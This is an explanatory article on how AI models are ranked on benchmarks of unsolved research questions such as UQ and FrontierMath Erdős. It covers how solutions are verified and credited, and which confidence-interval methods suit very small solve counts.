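# Ranking AI models on unsolved questions when few solutions have been verified

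## Benchmarks of unsolved questions and how they rank models

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, work like exams, in which a grader or a program compares each response with the question writers' answer key. A few newer benchmarks consist of questions that had no known answer when the benchmark came out. A model earns credit on these only after an expert or a proof-checking program confirms that its answer is right. A leading model may have only three or four confirmed answers out of several hundred questions, so a single answer can decide which of two models ranks higher.

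### Why ask questions without known answers

Exams for AI quickly become too easy. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) point out in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that by January 2026 models were scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU. To provide a harder test, they created Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from specialists. But the best score on it rose from 9.1% to 26.6% within weeks of its release, according to Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *UQ*. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, on new models because the top three all score around 95% (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026). *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports on four rounds of testing with a set of 100 mathematics questions. In the first round, 41 were not solved by any model. By the end of the last round,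 in September 2026, only one remained unsolved.

An exam can no longer rank strong models once they all get nearly perfect scores. Nie and colleagues also fault exams because their writers have to make them artificially hard, which moves the questions away from anything a person would want to know. Benchmarks built from real users' queries have the opposite weakness, since those queries tend to be easy and familiar. In principle, unsolved questions avoid both problems. People have left them unanswered, which suggests that they are hard, and somebody wants the answer, so a correct solution is useful regardless of how it affects the ranking.

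AI systems have already made significant contributions to research mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes these results as an "existence proof" because they establish that AI can do such work, but they don't show how often it succeeds. A fixed list of open problems also supplies what Epoch AI calls a "denominator", the total number of problems with which to compare the number solved.

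### From three million questions to 500

A team led from Stanford University built UQ (Unsolved Questions) from questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites whose users vote on each other's posts. The team collected roughly 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites and narrowed them down in three steps.

Simple rules removed most of the questions. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and have enough views and votes for its site (between 5 and 75 net upvotes, depending on how busy the site was). It also had to rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. The team dropped questions with images, and questions with "why" in the title, which tend to invite opinion. That left 33,916 questions.

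In the next round, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, attempted each question, and o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, then judged the question and the attempt together. A question was kept only if o4-mini judged it clear, answerable in principle and objectively checkable on each of three runs. o4-mini's average estimates also had to be 40% or less for the chance that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and 70% or less for the chance that a domain expert could solve the question. This left 7,685 questions.

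Human reviewers chose the final 500 questions. From the large sites, they mostly took the questions with the most votes, including the top 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Science accounts for 395 of the questions, technology for 52, science fiction and fantasy for 35, culture and recreation for 16, and finance for two.

Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may have gone unsolved more for lack of attention than for lack of a feasible answer. While preparing the paper, they solved one by identifying a comic that someone half remembered as a 1971 *Jeff Hawke* story, and a Stack Exchange user solved another. They suggest listing humans on the leaderboard with 2 out of 500, which would have tied for third place.

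### One question's path to the leaderboard

On 29 March 2016 a user of the Physics site asked how to calculate the temperature of Miller's planet, which orbits a black hole in the film *Interstellar*, from the black hole's mass and spin. A physics paper had put the temperature at about 890°C, because the black hole's gravity and the planet's own motion would intensify the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The user's calculation from gravity alone gave 42 kelvin, or about −231°C. UQ reproduces the question as *Radiative equilibrium in orbit of a black hole* (2016). It had gone unanswered for nine years and has 12 votes, just above the team's cut-off of 10 for physics.

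In August 2025 the team posted candidate answers from seven models. A candidate answer is one that a model has submitted and that nobody has yet shown to be right or wrong. Each went first to UQ's validator, an AI-based check that screens answers without access to the correct one. The validator is a series of instructions to o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. First, o3 guesses the question from the answer alone and compares its guess with the real question, which catches off-topic answers. It then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Every check runs three times, and a single rejection eliminates the answer. The team built the validator to filter out wrong answers, not to certify right ones, and it often makes mistakes.

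Only o4-mini's answer passed. It was a self-described "cook-book" that gave a full method in general relativity and a rougher shortcut. The team then asked the person who had posted the question. The poster replied that an ideal answer would actually work out the effect of the planet's motion, but added, "I would accept that as a StackExchange answer". On 12 August 2025, UQ marked the question as solved and credited o4-mini with a verified solution, meaning a candidate answer that a human expert or a formal checker has confirmed under the benchmark's rules.

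The answer from o3 opened with a promise of what the poster had found missing, a worked example that arrives at 800 to 900°C. The validator rejected the answer, and UQ lists no human review of it. Nobody has established whether it was right.

### The results of 2025

A model's solve count is its number of verified solutions, and its solve rate is that count divided by the number of questions it attempted. Nie and colleagues published the following results, with human verdicts as of 22 September 2025. All the models are from 2025 except GPT-4o, which is older, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

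| Model | Answers that passed the validator (of 500) | Passing answers that humans checked | Right answers among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All models, counting each question once | 144 | 91 | 10 |

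The bottom row is smaller than the sum of the rows above it because some questions had passing answers from more than one model. The solve counts add up to 11 for 10 solved questions, so two models must have solved the same one. Six of the ten came from mathematics, and one each from physics, statistics, programming and retrocomputing. Wrong answers commonly cited publications that do not exist. The team also set aside a "diamond" subset of 25 questions that had drawn especially strong interest on Stack Exchange. Four answers to these questions passed the validator. Humans checked three of them, and all three were wrong.

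The ranking of the models depends on the measure used. o3 came second by number of answers that passed the validator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came second by solve count. By the share of checked answers that were correct, Gemini moves up to first, with 3 of 10, DeepSeek-R1 is second, with 1 of 5, and o3-pro drops to fourth. None of these rankings is obviously the correct one. Reviewers had checked 46 of o3-pro's 75 passing answers but only 10 of Gemini's 25, and the checked answers were not a random sample, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

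### The live leaderboard

UQ also keeps a public leaderboard, which ranks models by the number of questions that pass human verification. In June 2026 UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* listed nine models. The top five were o3-pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their solve counts were the same as nine months earlier, and the total number of solved questions was still ten. GPT-4o was no longer listed, and two other 2025 models had been added, OpenAI's GPT-5 and K2-Think from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi.

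GPT-5 placed sixth with no verified solutions, although 88 of its answers passed the validator, more than any other model's. Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and K2-Think also had no verified solutions and placed seventh, eighth and ninth. Two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had one each and placed fourth and fifth. Within both groups, the order matches the number of answers that passed the validator, which appears to be the tie-breaker. If so, an AI-based check determines the order of the bottom four models on a leaderboard whose stated criterion is human verification. Nie and colleagues themselves caution against building leaderboards on validators.

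The leaderboard lists GPT-5's score as 0/500 but doesn't show how many of the 88 answers experts have reviewed, so the zero could mean that they rejected all of them or that they haven't reviewed any. The platform's pages for individual models give more detail. UQ's *DeepSeek R1* page, for instance, labels one passing answer as verified and four as having failed human verification, and the rest still need a human check.

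The paper places two of the ten solved questions on technology sites, but the board credits only one technology solution, to o3. In August 2026, UQ's *o3 Pro* page still showed none in that category. A difference of one answer would barely matter on an ordinary exam of 500 questions, but here it separates second place from third.

Nie and colleagues warned at the outset that initial rankings "may have limited informative value" because models solve very few questions and the team cannot verify all the candidate answers. They expected UQ to have little power to rank models until solutions accumulated, and few have so far. They suggested releasing a new version of the dataset once experts consider 20% of it, or 100 questions, solved.

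### How other benchmarks check answers

Verification is slow on UQ because most of its questions need a specialist with time to spare. Other benchmarks have chosen their questions, or their referees, differently:

- **Purpose-built programs.** Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, present HorizonMath, 113 mostly unsolved problems with scripts that test, for example, whether a proposed formula matches a reference value to as many as 20 digits.
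- **Formal proof.** The model has to write its proof in a language such as Lean, and a formal checker accepts it only if it is a correct proof of the stated claim.
- **Expert referees.** First Proof, which sets research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, relies on specialists to grade the answers; in its second batch, according to Nature, three problems defeated all four competing systems.
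- **AI judges.** They can read an answer to any question at little cost but are often wrong, which is why UQ uses them only to screen.

Wang and colleagues fault UQ for ambiguous questions, a brittle verifier and its dependence on volunteers. The ten solved questions and the long queue of unchecked answers support at least the last complaint. But their own method works only where the answer is a mathematical object that a computer can test, so it could not have identified the *Jeff Hawke* comic. Even where the method works, a match to 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula but not proof.

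### Two ideas from statistics

Small counts would be a problem even if reviewers had checked every answer. Luck affects which questions end up in a benchmark and what a model writes on a given day. Two standard tools help judge how much of a result luck could explain.

A confidence interval puts a range around a score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 exam questions right. Its true rate, the share it would get right over an endless supply of similar questions, may be somewhat higher or lower. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. With 600 right out of 1,000, it would shrink to between 57% and 63%. The "95%" means that if many teams each drew a fresh set of questions and calculated an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, though no team could tell whether its own did.

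A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance were involved. If a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the p-value is 0.11, because a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 11% of the time. For nine heads it is 0.02. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, and a high p-value does not show that the coin is fair either, because there may have been too few tosses to detect a bias. With four tosses, no result could be significant, since even four heads would give a p-value of 0.125.

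## What a count of verified solutions measures

A count of verified solutions can support three claims of very different strength. The first is that the model can solve at least one unsolved question, which the research organisation Epoch AI calls an existence proof. The second is that the model solved a certain number of questions on a particular list. The third is an estimate of the model's true solve rate on questions of this kind. Anyone choosing a model for a new problem needs the true solve rate, and a small count gives little information about it.

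### Existence proofs and rates

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open in August 2026. Models had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third during the run, but that attempt cost $405, so it did not count. Over all attempts, including some with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved five. Astra, other AI systems and people had together solved 17 by 29 October 2026, according to the benchmark's results page (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

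One success shows that a model can solve an unsolved problem, however many others it fails to solve. Showing this doesn't require a list of questions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements like this "a numerator without a denominator". Ten solutions would be equally good proof that a model can solve such problems whether it had tried ten or a thousand, but its success rate would be 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

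Even when the number of questions attempted is known, one solution gives a very imprecise estimate of a model's true solve rate. If a model solves one question out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A model that solved none of the same 100 questions could still have the higher true rate.

Small counts can still support rough claims. Two out of 68 is good evidence that Astra would fail on most conjectures of this kind with the same budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) makes only a rough claim, calling AI breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

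### When the list itself is what matters

One objection is that true rates are beside the point, because the questions on the list are the ones people want answered. The argument runs as follows:

1. The listed questions are worth answering for their own sake.
2. A confidence interval allows for luck in which questions ended up on the list, as if someone had drawn them at random from a larger pool.
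3. Nobody drew them from a pool, and every model attempted the whole list.
4. There is therefore no luck to allow for, and a model with four solutions did better than a model with three.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the launch post for a separate benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, explains that mathematicians contributed problems they would like to see solved. Epoch AI would ideally have sampled all unsolved mathematics at random, but it could use only problems whose solutions a program can check. Bloom, who picked the 68 Erdős conjectures, calls his choice "very personal and subjective". If the aim is only to record what happened on the list, luck in the choice of questions does not matter.

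But a model can also be lucky in its attempts. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* reports that three models each tried the same problem four times, and that one solved it once and the other two each solved it twice. The record may also be incomplete. Nie and colleagues could not get every passing answer on UQ checked, so nobody knows how many of its questions the models have solved.

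The objection also can't support any claim about how a model will do on the next question, which is usually what people want from a ranking, since a question with a verified solution no longer needs a model. Applying a result to a new question means assuming that the question resembles those on the list. Lists differ a great deal, and a solve rate on Bloom's list is a poor guide to the rate on the list in *OEIS Open* (2026), or the reverse. Bloom chose conjectures that many mathematicians had worked on. *OEIS Open* uses conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences. Most of these have probably received little attention, and a single mathematician proposed 37% of them.

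Epoch AI accepts that the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems matter in themselves. It says in its launch post that they will provide evidence of whether AI can solve problems of a given difficulty, but not a score for comparing models.

### From 100 conjectures to 87

Even a simple record of results on one list depends on what counts as an unsolved question and what counts as solving it. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had to decide both after the fact. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be little known and half moderately well known. The model was to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state its estimate for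 each. It then worked on the list until 1 September, with web access.

The raw result was 13 conjectures solved out of 100, but eight of the 100 were no longer open when the model stated its chances. It had solved two itself while drawing up the list, and other people had published solutions to the remaining six. The list wrongly described five of those as open. Without these eight, the result was 11 out of 92.

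Two of the 11 answers worked only because of a mistake in the question's wording. One question was a conjecture that, under certain conditions, only quadratic functions satisfy an equation with an adjustable number, *a*. The study's version allowed *a* to be zero, in which case every function the conjecture covers satisfies the equation, so the model could refute it with a short formula. The other question left out a technical condition that the original authors had intended. Both answers were correct for the questions as written, but neither solved the problem mathematicians cared about. Khaitan and colleagues counted both answers as failures and then removed the two questions, along with three others that did not make a clear true-or-false claim.

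| Rule for counting | Solved | Out of | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the original list | 13 | 100 | 13.0% |
| Leave out conjectures already solved | 11 | 92 | 12.0% |
| Also count the two literal answers as failures | 9 | 92 | 9.8% |
| Also leave out the five badly posed questions | 9 | 87 | 10.3% |

The solve rate changes by about three percentage points, but the solve count falls by almost a third. A drop that size could easily change the ranking on a leaderboard as close as UQ's.

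Khaitan and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 18.5% for the final rate. This is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the conjectures were unrelated, and five of the nine solutions came from two lines of argument. The formal proofs of most of the nine also assume some geometric facts, because Lean's mathematical library doesn't yet contain them. Since the model chose conjectures that it predicted it could solve, the 10% rate is not an estimate for geometric analysis as a whole.

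Together, the model's forecasts implied about 54 solutions, six times the actual number. When each solved conjecture was paired with each unsolved one, the solved one had the higher forecast in about 71% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But the 95% interval for this figure was 41% to 91% in an analysis that kept related conjectures together, so the forecasts may have been no better than guessing at separating easy conjectures from hard ones.

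### Old results and partial answers

Khaitan and colleagues concede that some of the nine solutions may have been rediscoveries. Ruling this out would take a uniform search of the literature. Such a search can find a published solution, but it can't determine how new an answer is. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes degrees of overlap with earlier work. At one extreme, a model repeats a proof from its training data. Nearer the other, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do.

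Finding an existing source can completely solve a UQ question, as when someone wants to identify a half-remembered comic. UQ's solve count therefore mixes success at finding sources with success at proving results.

When a question has several parts, the count also depends on whether partial solutions are included. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent settled nine statements from seven problems, but unambiguously solved only four of the seven. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) write in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October 2026 release reported results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, with full solutions to 63% of the 372 and only special cases of another 27%. The solve rate is about 9% if every result counts and about 6% if only full solutions do.

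### Changing verdicts at FrontierMath: Open Problems

Several entries in Epoch AI's log of changes to FrontierMath: Open Problems concern problems that AI had helped to solve. The first AI solution was to the hypergraph problem, which asks for large networks whose links can join more than two points. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it. Brian confirmed the solution and called it "exciting".

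On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it had decided that the problem was too minor, regardless of what the AI solution contained. Under Epoch AI's criteria, even a problem in the lowest tier should be at least ten years old, and this one was seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published the same day, counted three problems solved by AI, so a single decision of this kind can change the count substantially.

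The removal has a good case behind it, since a problem's importance doesn't depend on who solves it. But people are likely to look harder at a problem once AI has solved it. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem that also had an AI-generated solution, because no solution to it would have been publishable in its own right. If a benchmark's owners mostly re-examine solved problems, its solve counts will tend to fall. They could avoid this by reviewing the whole list at once, with reviewers who don't know which problems have solutions.

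Dividing credit between people and AI is also hard. On 11 August Epoch AI marked the inverse Galois problem for the group M23, a problem about the symmetries of polynomials, as solved by humans. The solvers had used AI, and one of them said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. The next day Epoch AI marked another problem as solved by AI, although the announcement credited three people as well as Anthropic's Claude. The problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Epoch AI said it would revise this provisional verdict if the people turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas. In *New Hadamard matrices*, the mathematician Nechita guessed that the solution came from a combination of new ideas, a very strong model,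 a lot of computing, and software that kept the model working towards an exact solution.

On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. It had previously marked such problems as solved by humans. It now suggests counting them as AI solutions if the only options are human and AI. The same solution could therefore change from human to AI in a count without any new evidence about who did what.

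The rule for crediting solutions can change totals considerably. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems, includes 110 that now have solutions. The published material credits AI with the key mathematics in 55 of them. Another 36 solutions are attributed to people who disclosed help from AI, and the remaining 19 have no mention of AI help. AI's share of the solutions is therefore 50% if assistance doesn't count and 83% if it does. Ranking models also requires deciding which model gets the credit, and a model working with several experts has an obvious advantage over one working alone.

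### Questions that may have no answer

Some questions on these lists may be impossible to solve in the required form. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its programs can check a mathematical object that a model has found, but not a proof that no such object exists. In other cases the object may exist but be too large for the program to handle. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, so no answer can pass if the conjecture is true.

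When the benchmark had 50 problems, the estimate implied that between 5 and 20 of them were unsolvable. A model that solved six would have solved 12% of the full list, but 13% of the solvable problems if there were 45 of them and 20% if there were 30. Unsolvable problems don't affect which of two models has solved more of the same list, because both fail on them. But they make comparisons of solve rates from different lists misleading, and they leave the highest possible score unknown. Daniel Litt, a mathematician on the Epoch AI editorial board, concludes that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated".

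Epoch AI sometimes changes the list when its view of a problem changes. In September 2026 it dropped a problem because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. If someone proves that a problem on the list is impossible, Epoch AI will count it as solved if AI did most of the work and remove it if people did.

FrontierMath Erdős largely avoids impossible problems by letting a model either prove or disprove each conjecture, though some conjectures may be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms. One discovery could also count as several solves. For example, one problem asks how many colours it takes to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark lists each possibility as a separate conjecture. Proving any one of them would disprove the other two, which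 could add three to a model's solve count.

Later models may learn the solutions to solved conjectures in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out every conjecture solved before a new model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. By late October, 17 conjectures had been solved, so at most 51 would remain for a model trained on later data. The remaining list would exclude both conjectures counted in GPT-6 Astra's score, so that model would tie at zero with the four it had beaten.

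## How uncertain a score is when few questions are solved

o3-pro's four verified solutions on UQ give it a solve rate of 0.8%. Its true rate could plausibly be less than half of that or more than twice as high, even if every unchecked answer is wrong. The error bars that AI researchers usually publish are unreliable at such low counts, and for a model with no solutions they vanish altogether.

### The usual error bar and where it fails

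Most published error bars rely on the central limit theorem, a result in statistics according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. If a model solves *s* questions out of *n*, its solve rate is *r* = *s*/*n*, and the usual 95% confidence interval is

*r* ± 1.96 × √( *r*(1 − *r*) / *n* )

The square root is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the true rate by chance. For 60 right answers out of 100, the formula gives a range of 50% to 70%. For o3-pro's four out of 500, it gives 0.02% to 1.58%, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro's three out of 500, it gives −0.08% to 1.28%, although a solve rate can't be negative. For a model that solved nothing, *r* is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never solve a question of this kind.

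The formula fails because it uses the score itself to estimate how much the score varies by chance. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would solve an average of one question in a set of 500, but about 37% of the time it would solve none. The formula would then give an error bar of zero width around a score of zero, which excludes the true rate.

A longer list of questions doesn't necessarily help, because what matters is how many the model solved. The lower end of the interval drops below zero whenever a model solves one to three questions, whether the list has 500 questions or 5,000.

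### Intervals that work for small counts

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, takes each possible true rate in turn and asks whether the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. The difference from the usual method is that the standard error comes from the possible true rate, not from the score. Writing *z* for 1.96, the ends of the interval are

( *s* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √( *s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4 ) ) / ( *n* + *z*² )

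For zero solutions, this runs from 0 to *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 0.76% with 500 questions.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, does without the bell curve and uses exact probabilities. Its upper end is the true rate *p* at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of solving *s* questions or fewer:

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025, adding up the terms from *k* = 0 to *k* = *s*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from *n*. The lower end is the rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of solving *s* or more questions, so the sum runs from *s* to *n* instead. If *s* is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

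A Bayesian calculation starts with an assumption about the true rate and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the updated probabilities, known as the posterior, follow a standard curve:

Beta( 1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s* )

Cutting 2.5% of the area off each end of this curve leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the starting assumption, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The assumption is odd for unsolved questions, since hardly anyone would think a 50% solve rate on UQ is as likely as 1%. It makes little difference with 500 questions, but with 25 questions and no solutions, the posterior mean is still 3.7%.

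For a score of zero there is also a shortcut called the rule of three. A model with true rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of solving none of *n* questions. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A model with no solutions out of 500 therefore has an upper limit of about 0.6%. This is lower than the Clopper-Pearson figure because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end. For UQ's "diamond" subset of 25 questions, on which no model has a verified solution, the limit is 12%. The rule breaks down on very short lists. For UQ's two finance questions it gives 150%, and the exact calculation gives 78%.

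The table applies these methods to the solve counts on UQ. All figures are 95% intervals for the true solve rate, in per cent.

| Solved out of 500 | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (o3-pro) | 0.02 to 1.58 | 0.31 to 2.04 | 0.22 to 2.04 | 0.32 to 2.03 |
| 3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | −0.08 to 1.28 | 0.20 to 1.75 | 0.12 to 1.74 | 0.22 to 1.74 |
| 2 (o4-mini) | −0.15 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 1.45 | 0.05 to 1.44 | 0.12 to 1.43 |
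| 1 (o3, DeepSeek-R1) | −0.19 to 0.59 | 0.04 to 1.12 | 0.01 to 1.11 | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| 0 (Claude Opus 4 and others) | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.76 | 0 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.73 |

The last three columns give similar upper limits for the true rate, but their lower limits differ more. For a single solution, the Wilson lower limit is about seven times the Clopper-Pearson one.

### How often the intervals are right

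With simulated results, it is easy to check whether 95% intervals contain the true rate as often as they should. Nobody can check this on a real benchmark, because the true rate is unknown. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated several kinds of interval for all 80,000 sets and measured each kind's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate.

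The usual formula was unreliable on small sets. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws a sample from the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. When a model solves no questions, every redraw contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as it does with the usual formula. The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior came close to 95% at every size. Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but were wider than necessary.

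The problem also occurs on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues calculated error bars for a test of only 20 questions, in which models spell out words using 26 tools, one for each letter. The usual formula gave some models error bars of zero width and others error bars that extended below 0% or above 100%.

They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, and say these perform no worse than the usual formula on large ones. They decline to name a number of questions above which the usual formula becomes safe, since that also depends on how many questions are solved. UQ's 500 questions would be plenty if models solved half of them, but are too few when models solve only a handful.

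Their simulations are weaker evidence about solve rates as low as UQ's, because only about one in 100 of the simulated models had a true rate below 1%, and the extra tests used average rates of about 17% or more. The Wilson interval looks less favourable in exact calculations for 500 questions. If the true rate is 0.2%, the usual formula's interval contains it 63% of the time, the Wilson interval 92% and the Clopper-Pearson interval 98%. At 0.8%, the figures are 91%, 93% and 96%. The Beta posterior does as well as Wilson at both rates. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the safer choice when a model has only a handful of solutions, and its interval is only slightly wider.

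### Related questions

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, meaning that solving one doesn't change the chance of solving another. Many benchmarks break this assumption. A reading test, for example, may ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get most of them wrong. Ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so the interval should be wider.

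The standard correction enlarges the standard error when results within a group tend to rise and fall together. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated groups of questions, where each group had its own success rate scattered around the model's overall rate, and found that its intervals were still too narrow on small sets. Only a Bayesian model that estimated both the overall rate and how much the groups differed had the right coverage at every size. When a model solves no questions, the corrected standard error is still zero, because it is calculated from each result's distance from the average, and all those distances are zero.

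FrontierMath Erdős contains groups like these. Seven of its 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Bloom chose problems that don't directly imply one another, but Adamczewski and Bloom accept that one new insight might settle all seven, though they would find this very surprising. Settling all seven would raise a model's score by ten percentage points. Three more conjectures are rival answers to one question about colouring the plane, and another two are parts of one problem. If each group were either solved or missed as a whole, the list would amount to 59 independent questions instead of 68, and the rule of three's limit for a score of zero would rise from 4.4% to 5.1%.

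### The scores on FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom selected the conjectures from 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He required that a solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models worked without internet access, but they had mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. Each had up to 72 hours of working time per conjecture as well as the $300 budget. Epoch AI published these scores on 1 September 2026, to which the table adds Clopper-Pearson intervals:

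| Model | Solved out of 68 | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 | 3% | 0.4% to 10.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |

The results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark uses error bars of one standard error in each direction and gives no special rule for scores of zero. By the usual formula, Astra's bar would run from 0.9% to 5.0%. Bars of this length are meant to contain the true rate only about 68% of the time, so they look more precise than a 95% interval. The other four models scored zero and would have no visible bars, although their true rates could be higher than Astra's score.

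Anything calculated from the score is also uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate and estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000. The same calculation at the two ends of Astra's interval gives about $3,000 and $84,000.

Intervals don't account for the possibility that a test measures something slightly different from what people want to know. A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. The scores may therefore understate the models' mathematical ability, and a longer list of conjectures wouldn't correct this.

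### What happened when Astra tried again

Astra's two successes were its disproof of conjecture 74, about the number of colours needed for certain infinite networks, and its proof of conjecture 126, about the prime factors of sums. It also disproved conjecture 1, but this did not count towards its score because the true cost was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the test software charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half Astra's own. Attempts that appeared to reach the limit had really cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterwards. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had spent $300, and an accurate display might have changed how it worked.

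They also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The table lists the five conjectures that Astra solved at least once:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Successes within $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 | 0 |
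| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 | 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 0 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 0 |

Astra solved three of the five conjectures in some attempts but not in others. Anyone who gave Astra only one attempt at Conjecture 1, which had been open since 1931, might have concluded that the model could not solve it.

These results roughly indicate how much a single-attempt score could vary, if each budget is considered separately. At $300, each run would have scored two, because every attempt at conjectures 74 and 126 succeeded within the limit and no other success cost less than $300. But with so few attempts, the true success rates could be lower than 100%. Six successes in six attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 54%, and four in four with one as low as 40%.

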